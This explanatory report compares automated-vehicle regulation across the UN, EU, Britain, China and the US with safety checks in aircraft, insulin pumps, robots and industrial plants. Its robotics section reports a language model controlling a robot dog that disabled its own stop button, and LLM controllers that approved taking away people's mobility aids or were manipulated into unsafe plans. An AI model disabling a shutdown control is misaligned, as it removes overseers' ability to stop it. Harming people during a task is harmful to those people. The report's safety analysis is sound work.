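Before approving a car, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning how the company assigns responsibility and finds and corrects risks. The system must cover suppliers and the car's whole life, from design to use on the road. Such an audit might have exposed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators before the crash in Tempe. However, a well-organised company can still build a poor perception system.

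The manufacturer must also provide a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The rules on simulation are unusually detailed and require the manufacturer to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools, as well as the qualifications of the staff who work with it. The Alliance considers the requirement on staff qualifications excessive. Qualifications are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, since even a highly qualified team can assume that sensors work perfectly, but a record of the simulator's limits would reveal that assumption to the authority.

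Under the GTR, each country may run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results, but the rules do not precisely define the test scenarios. They also require an independent review of the safety case but, as the Alliance notes, do not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. Carmakers want to use their own staff from a separate department, mainly to protect trade secrets. Consumer Reports wants regulators or outside experts to check the claims, because otherwise the company alone would decide whether its car is safe enough. An outside reviewer can keep secrets under a contract, so a shortage of people with the right skills is probably the stronger practical objection to outside review. The Alliance thinks no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the rules intend.

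### After the cars go on the road

Manufacturers have to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, submit short-term reports on serious events, and report regularly on broader trends. Events that must be reported include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance argues that a visit to a pharmacy for a bandage might count as medical attention, and that a light knock to a sensor can mean a driverless car needs towing. It would prefer the thresholds in the American reporting order.

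According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE noted in April 2026 that a manufacturer must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. A car that came to a controlled stop in front of a fire station would not have to be reported for that reason alone, even though stationary cars did the most harm during the San Francisco blackout.

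The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and report warning signs such as near misses. In research the Commission presented in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, two such warning signs were tested on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This makes it useful for comparing software releases long before anyone could measure their death rates, although a fleet could keep good distances and still make rare, serious errors of other kinds.

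Each car must also carry a data recorder for automated driving. Such a record let investigators reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail, whereas some crashes in poor visibility may have been missed because Tesla's data was limited. Britain has pointed out that the UN rules do not yet require the recorder to log when someone remotely disables the automation.

### Does every action need a check?

The UN rules mostly cover how the car behaves and how the company manages risk. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

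The published provisions do not require a separate checker that accepts or rejects each control action. A car still needs some monitoring, because it cannot respond to a failure it has not detected, and the handover rule requires it to check the person before handing over control. But the manufacturer decides how to prevent harmful braking, steering and acceleration commands. It could use a doer and a checker, or try to persuade the authority that a single network is good enough.

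The flooded road in San Antonio shows how an outcome-based rule differs from a rule about checks. Under an outcome-based rule, an authority could conclude that the car should not have driven into the water. A rule about checks would have required the company to compare the planned path with the software's flood warning before the car moved on. That rule would have applied earlier in this case, but a regulator would have had to anticipate floods or write a rule general enough to cover them. Such a general rule might require the software to reject any plan that conflicts with a hazard it has already detected, although this leaves open how certain the detection has to be.

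This approach is harder to apply to end-to-end systems. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group study whether these systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to examine how they reach a decision, reproduce that decision or find the cause of an accident. It would be sensible to require such a system to output enough information about the scene for other software to check its plan.

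In October, Britain found a more basic problem, which is that some duties in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for how an authority should assess them. Amendments are under way, but GlobalAutoRegs lists intermediate drafts for January 2028 and final drafts for January 2029.

### Cybersecurity and updates

UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to get a certificate for the way it manages cybersecurity, and then to show for each type of vehicle that it has assessed the risks and dealt with them. An annex lists threats, including false satellite signals and corrupted updates, and matches them with defences. The manufacturer must keep watching for attacks after the vehicles are sold and report to the authority at least once a year.

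One of the listed defences is for the vehicle to verify that the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered. The check runs during driving, but it doesn't test whether a command makes sense. If stickers on a sign mislead the planner into sending a command to accelerate towards a crossing lorry, the command still passes the check because it is authentic and unaltered.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must track which software is in each car, protect updates against tampering, and check before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state. The same rules apply to retrained neural networks. According to a document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road, and retraining creates a new version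 that the manufacturer must validate and assess again.

The difficult step is working out what an update affects. A manufacturer that examined only the changed part could follow Regulation 156's procedure and still miss a fault like the one in Waymo's school-bus recall.

### Europe and Britain

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to EUR-Lex, they require a safety management system, tests based on traffic scenarios, evidence that simulations are valid and reports on cars in use, as the UN rules do. They were written for small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. The EU will probably bring Regulation 185 into this system soon after the regulation takes effect. Traffic law and permission to run a taxi service remain largely national, even for approved cars.

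That division creates a difficulty at borders. In comments on draft approval rules, ETSC argued that auditing paperwork is not enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic law, and that authorities should test the car in that country. It also wanted them to test whether the car recognises when it has crossed a border.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that the cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them. A fleet could meet the second condition by being safer on average and still fail the first, so the first condition partly addresses Koopman's objection to averages.

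Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The government is still working out how to apply the standard Parliament chose, and in June 2026 it published *Automated Vehicles: Statement of Safety Principles Consultation*, which also considers the UN rules. The government has aimed to bring the whole Act into operation in the second half of 2027.

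### China

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the draft GTR but are more detailed.

The UN guidance, for example, accepts several end states for the stopping manoeuvre, while the Chinese standard requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes and to aim for the roadside without blocking traffic. The car may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. Afterwards, nobody can reactivate the system without first restarting the car, which prevents control from switching back and forth after a fault. Britain has noted that the UN rules do not yet cover reactivation after a fault has cleared.

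These details make the manoeuvre much easier to test. They could also force a car across a busy lane when waiting would be safer, depending largely on how inspectors interpret "severe".

### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards. NHTSA can then investigate, test the car and order a recall. No federal standard yet covers how well an ADS drives, but NHTSA treats the ADS as motor vehicle equipment, so it can act if the system has a safety defect. Waymo's driving errors around school buses, floods and roadworks led to recalls in this way.

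The existing standards assume a human driver, so Zoox needed an exemption for its taxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It obtained one in July 2026. Federal law generally limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, but exempting a vehicle from rules on mirrors or brake pedals does not test how well its software drives. Consumer Reports wants exemptions to stay limited and depend on published evidence, because otherwise a broad claim of overall safety could replace specific standards.

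Tesla's Cybercab, also designed without a steering wheel or pedals, came under audit in September 2026. Audits matter a great deal under self-certification because no authority has to approve a car before it goes on sale. They let the regulator examine the basis for a manufacturer's declaration, but they may come after the cars are on the road.

NHTSA has proposed both revised standards and voluntary measures. In September 2025 the government announced plans to revise standards on gear displays, windscreen wipers and lamps for cars without drivers. The revisions would remove the need for some exemptions but would not set a standard for driving. In January 2025 NHTSA had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would accept more oversight. In July 2026 it began work on new voluntary guidance that could cover safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The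 comment period runs until July 2027.

The Alliance doubts that the UN rules fit the US system. Federal standards must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, so requiring a safety case would take a different kind of regulation. NHTSA also lacks the legal power to approve cars in advance. The Alliance still supported adopting the global technical regulation (GTR).

States license drivers and control how vehicles operate on their roads. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) describes this as shared oversight. State action can be faster than a federal recall, as it was when California banned Waymo from freeways. But a car may face different rules in each state, and carmakers want a federal law to prevent that. In a survey that Consumer Reports cites, 52% of American adults wanted local governments to keep the power to decide whether driverless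 cars may use their roads, and 21% did not.

A separate federal rule, from the Department of Commerce, bars connected cars from using certain communications and automated-driving software with close links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule reduces the risk that a hostile government could use a supplier to gain access to many cars at once. It does not address flaws in software from elsewhere, such as those that let researchers take control of a Nissan Leaf.

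### Outcomes or fixed tests?

Regulators who specify outcomes leave engineers free to find better ways of meeting them. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run state motor-vehicle departments, supports the GTR for this reason. A rule written in 2018 that required a particular lidar check might by now be holding back better sensors. Fixed tests also give manufacturers a reason to prepare for those particular tests. If every car has to brake for an adult-sized dummy that crosses at 5 km/h in daylight, a company can pass without making its cars any better at detecting a child at dusk.

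Fixed tests have the advantage that everyone can see whether a car has passed. An authority with few specialists can run a braking test more easily than it can find a flaw in a safety case of several thousand pages, and manufacturers know in advance what they have to achieve. The idea is also popular. In the Consumer Reports survey that asked about local powers, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, and another 20% supported it somewhat.

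Some requirements go untested even though they would be easy to test. ETSC welcomed a requirement for cars to anticipate danger but complained that the draft rules did not explicitly include it in the assessment. A track test could measure how much a car slows beside a row of parked vans outside a school, before any child appears. In Santa Monica, how much the car slowed in advance was the part of its behaviour most open to question.

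The two approaches work best together. Fixed tests can set a minimum for situations that have already caused harm, such as stopped school buses, flooded roads and people under the car, and the safety case can cover other situations. Authorities could make the tests harder to prepare for by publishing the type of situation but choosing the speed, lighting and positions on the day. They would also have to repeat the relevant tests after major updates.

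## How do aircraft, medical devices, robots and industrial plants check automated actions?

Autopilots have flown aircraft, pumps have dosed drugs and chemical plants have shut valves automatically for decades, so their engineers have had longer than carmakers to work out how to check automated actions. Aircraft, medical devices, robots and industrial plants differ in what limits an automated action, what the machine falls back on, and how well these safeguards have worked.

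### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

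In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots raised it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS pushed it down again about five seconds after they released the switch. The cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

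Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, but an early safety analysis had assumed 0.6 degrees. MCAS also reset whenever the pilots corrected it, so nothing limited the total movement. Two uncorrected activations could take the stabiliser almost to its nose-down limit.

Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both accidents. Boeing's revised software keeps MCAS off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and on both flights the difference was several times larger. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but keeping MCAS off is enough because the aircraft can fly safely without it.

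With a limit on its total authority, MCAS would still have pushed the nose down once for no reason, but the pilots could then have held the aircraft level by pulling back on the column. Boeing added this limit too. It is useful because several sensors can give the same wrong reading. Near Perpignan in 2008, two of an Airbus A320's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar readings, and the aircraft's computers rejected the third, which was working. The crew then tested the low-speed protection that relied on those sensors, and the aircraft crashed.

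MCAS was conventional software, not AI. It did what its specification required, so a mathematical proof that the code met the specification would not have revealed the problem. The mistakes were in the specification and in Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and correct it.

### A takeover at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters also takes the controls from a pilot, but only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

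The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height every second. If it needs 1.5 seconds to roll level, it loses 150 metres, then roughly another 135 during the pull-up. The system has to act at about 285 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

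Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, says the system should activate only when it has to prevent a collision. Acting earlier would leave a larger safety margin, but fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, and they would soon distrust a system that kept interrupting them. The pilot can also override the system.

The anti-crash system entered service in late 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business has credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two of the cases, both from 2020, in which the pilots lost consciousness and would almost certainly have died without it.

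These cases are convincing because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. They don't show how often the system failed to act or acted needlessly. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes and thereby nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, but AFRL helped build the system.

The system also can't prevent every crash. Taiwan lost an F-16 without Auto GCAS in January 2026, and lawmakers pressed the air force to install it sooner. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force thinks a computer failure could have caused the crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have saved the pilot, because it needs working flight controls.

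### A standard for aircraft with complex software

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the same idea into a general method of runtime assurance. It is a relative of the Simplex architecture described earlier. ASTM, a standards body, wrote it mainly for drones that contain a "complex function", meaning hardware or software that has not gone through aviation's usual assurance process. A neural network is one example. Four trusted parts surround the complex function:

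- The input manager tests whether incoming data are consistent with one another and with how the aircraft can behave.
- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and reacts at a threshold set inside the true safety limit.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, for example by levelling off.
- The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function, as the monitor directs.

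F3269's worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. The standard also allows a person to serve as the complex function, as the pilot effectively does in an F-16.

The most demanding part of the method in *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, is its coverage requirement. In every situation where the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect the function's misbehaviour, and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid the aircraft to operate in that situation.

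Suppose a delivery drone's recovery function is to land immediately. That may be acceptable over farmland but not over a crowded stadium, so the drone isn't allowed to fly over the stadium, even if its neural network flies it well. The same logic supports Kröger and Brettin's suggestion that cars should avoid roads with no acceptable place to stop.

The trusted parts must also meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise need. If an error in the complex function could destroy the aircraft, even a simple monitor needs the most rigorous development process. ASTM expects that this approach will let developers update the complex function without repeating most of the approval work, though they would still have to test the monitor with each new version.

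The F-16's record is encouraging for this design, but it comes from supervising human pilots over terrain that doesn't move, so it is much weaker evidence about supervising a neural network in crowded airspace.

### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death, and too little can within hours cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

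An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has delivered, and each dose keeps working for several hours. The dosing algorithm therefore subtracts insulin that is still active from any new dose, and the pump limits how much it can deliver. Tandem's Control-IQ, a widely used algorithm, gives an automatic correction at most once an hour and delivers 60% of the calculated amount.

Suppose a person's glucose is 120 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 250. The target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. The full correction would be (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units, which would lower glucose by 140, more than the person has. If the pump is limited to 60% of that dose, it delivers about 1.7 units. This limit reduces the harm from the sensor error, but glucose still falls to about 36, which is dangerously low.

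The next safeguard suspends insulin when the algorithm predicts low glucose. If a reading of 110 mg/dL is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 50 mg/dL in half an hour, so the pump stops delivering insulin immediately. This works only if the sensor is accurate when the algorithm makes the prediction.

Some checks look for signs that an automated system isn't working properly. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump leaves its automatic mode if it has delivered insulin at the maximum rate for four hours or the minimum rate for two and a half hours. Either may mean that the sensor is wrong or that insulin is not reaching the body. The pump then asks the user for a blood glucose test and can deliver insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes.

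In a six-month trial of Control-IQ, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, the share of time that the 112 users spent with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but one person using Control-IQ had ketoacidosis.

The trial was too small to measure rare failures. Its 112 users provided about 56 years of use in total, so by the 3/N rule, the trial could have recorded no severe lows even if the true rate were one every 19 years of use.

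Recalls have exposed faults that such trials miss. In 2024 Tandem corrected a phone app that did not calculate doses but could still stop insulin delivery. The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported 224 injuries.

In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave false low readings, and reported seven deaths and 736 serious injuries possibly linked to the problem. The warning covered everyone who used the sensors, including people who decided their own doses. In an automated system, a false low reading could make the pump withhold insulin the person needs. Suspending insulin protects against low blood sugar but slowly increases the risk of high blood sugar, so the pump also needs an alarm that wakes its user.

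### Robot arms and the people beside them

A factory robot can usually stop in a fraction of a second without making anything worse. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, relies heavily on this. Its 2025 edition includes rules, previously published separately, for robots that share a space with people.

One method is to slow or stop the robot before a person can reach it. The required distance between them covers the person's approach, the robot's movement before it starts to brake, its braking distance and a margin for measurement errors. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the standard normally assumes. The robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, starts to brake after 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop.

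The person covers 0.64 metres in that time, and the arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.19 metres away. The calculation resembles the safe-distance formula for cars, but it uses the much more cautious assumption that anyone nearby may walk straight into the robot's path.

The other method permits contact but limits its force. The guidance values depend on the part of the body. A robot may press a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but a face with only 65 newtons. The limits apply to the whole task, including what the robot is holding, so a robot that is safe with an empty gripper may not be safe with a knife in it.

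A 2023 US study by Larry Layne found 41 deaths involving robots at work between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them the robot struck the person, often while moving under its own power. The total is small for 26 years, but nobody counted the hours people spent near robots, so the death rate is unknown. Much of the protection also came from fences, which don't protect someone who has to go inside to repair the machine.

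### Robots that language models direct

A language model can turn a request such as "clear the table" into robot movements. The robot's speed and force limits can still apply, because the controller enforces them regardless of where a command came from. But a robot moving slowly and gently can cause a fire by putting a metal bowl in a microwave, or poison someone by leaving bleach in a drinking glass.

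*SafeAgentBench*, revised in 2025, uses 750 tasks in a simulated home to test whether robots directed by a language model refuse hazardous instructions. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks, and replacing its language model with another made little difference.

Robots need to do more than refuse dangerous requests, because an ordinary task can become dangerous partway through. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests models on 161 household scenarios in which a robot has to deal with a hazard at the right time, such as by moving a cloth away from a hob before turning it on. The models often failed to do so. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but they then completed fewer tasks.

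Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested several chatbots as robot controllers in a 2025 study in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. Every model failed the safety tests. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, even though people who rely on such aids compare losing one to breaking a leg.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, also from 2025, gave a better result. The best system agreed with people's judgements of what was acceptable 84.3% of the time when it was given written rules generated by another model. The benchmark's questions were partly based on hospital injury reports. But judging a described action is easier than noticing the danger while carrying out a task. Even 84% would be far too low for a robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day. Newer models may do better on all of these tests.

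Safety filters can check a model's plan before the robot acts on it. RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues described in 2025, uses a second language model to turn general rules into precise ones for the robot's surroundings. A rule against harming people might become "never enter the corridor where someone is working". Conventional software then checks the plan against these precise rules, which are written in temporal logic, and changes the plan if it breaks one. When the researchers manipulated the robot's instructions, the filter cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to under 2.5%.

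That is a large improvement, but the second model still has to choose the right rules, and the filter can't protect a person who is missing from the robot's map. Lukas Brunke and colleagues applied a similar idea directly to movement. Their software used a language model to identify that a cup of water should not pass over a laptop, then enforced that rule with a control barrier function. The function can keep the cup out of the forbidden space very reliably, but only if the language model has identified that space.

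A stop button should work independently of the AI model controlling the machine. In a 2026 demonstration by Palisade Research, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes altered the software behind the stop button, so that pressing it no longer stopped the robot. A button that cuts the motors' power through its own circuit would have prevented this.

### Industrial plants

A chemical plant normally has two separate systems connected to the same process. The control system adjusts valves and heaters to keep production running. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, computer and valves. It acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, and then shuts the equipment down regardless of the control system's commands.

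Suppose a reactor normally runs at 10 bar and the safety system closes the feed valve at 15. Many plants use three pressure sensors and shut down when any two read above the limit. If each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed without anyone noticing, the chance that at least two have failed is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%. A single faulty sensor also can't cause a needless shutdown. Both advantages depend on the sensors failing independently, and a blockage in a pipe that feeds all three would make them fail together.

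An independent safety system also needs regular tests, because it may go unused for years and can fail without anyone noticing. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it could not work because staff had not fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in position. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

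In 2017, attackers put malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers' redundant processors detected a mismatch in their programs and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. If the attackers had avoided the mismatch, they might have disabled the plant's protection before causing an accident.

Industrial plants are starting to use AI in their control systems. On 3 December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries published voluntary guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

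Guidance for industrial plants from CISA and its partners says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can be unreliable and produce false information. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance falls below a set threshold.

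The guidance's preferred designs send data from the plant to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the plant. An AI that predicts when a generator will need repair can work this way because it only reads measurements. An AI that adjusts a valve needs a route for sending commands into the plant, and an attacker could use that route too.

According to the guidance, human oversight has limits. Problems can escalate before operators are aware of them, and people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. False alarms make oversight even less reliable. Suppose an AI tests 1,000 pumps a day, one of which is failing. If it detects 90% of failing pumps and raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy ones, it produces about 11 false alarms for each real one, and operators may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

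The agencies therefore ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. They do not set an acceptable ratio, which probably has to be different for a spare pump than for a reactor.

In 2018 Google and DeepMind described an AI that directly controlled the cooling in Google's data centres. They reported average energy savings of around 30%. The local control system checked each command against the operators' safety limits, and conventional rules could take over at any time. This fallback suits cooling because building temperatures usually change slowly enough for it to act.

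### What carries over to cars

The protections in these machines depend heavily on what happens after the automation stops.

| Machine | Fallback | How long the fallback stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Roll level and pull up | Usually long enough for the pilot to recover |
| Insulin pump | A fixed, cautious dose | A few hours at most without a check |
| Robot arm | Brakes on and motors off | Indefinitely, unless the arm has trapped someone |
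| Walking robot | Sit or lie down under control | Indefinitely once down, but cutting its power while it stands makes it fall |
| Chemical plant | Close the feed and remove heat | As long as cooling and pressure relief work |
| Driverless car | Stop in a suitable place | Depends on the road and the traffic |

Several of these methods would also work well in cars. A car can compare sensors before it acts, as the revised MCAS does, and the limit on total authority can be applied to steering. If a lane-keeping program may shift the car by 30 centimetres and that allowance resets after each correction, ten wrong corrections could move the car 3 metres, almost a full lane. A limit on the total shift would prevent this. Carmakers can also adopt F3269's rule on coverage and regularly test backup brakes and steering, so that a fault like Buncefield's does not go unnoticed.

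Waiting until the last moment to intervene works less well for cars than for the F-16, although automatic emergency braking already does this. The F-16 has a stored map of the ground, which doesn't move, but a pedestrian can change direction while a car is braking. The F-16 can also nearly always escape upwards, whereas a car may have a lorry close behind it and a cyclist alongside.

Factories keep people away from robots with fences or slow the robot when someone approaches. A car that stopped whenever a person came within reach could not drive down a busy street. Plants and aircraft also have trained staff nearby, while a driverless taxi may have only a passenger in the back and a remote worker who is handling other cars.

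Chemical plants and driverless cars differ most in how they stop safely. Engineers can choose a plant's shutdown state before construction and test it on site. A driverless car has to find a place to stop during the journey, perhaps with damaged sensors, and stopping where it was suitable a minute ago may now block an ambulance.
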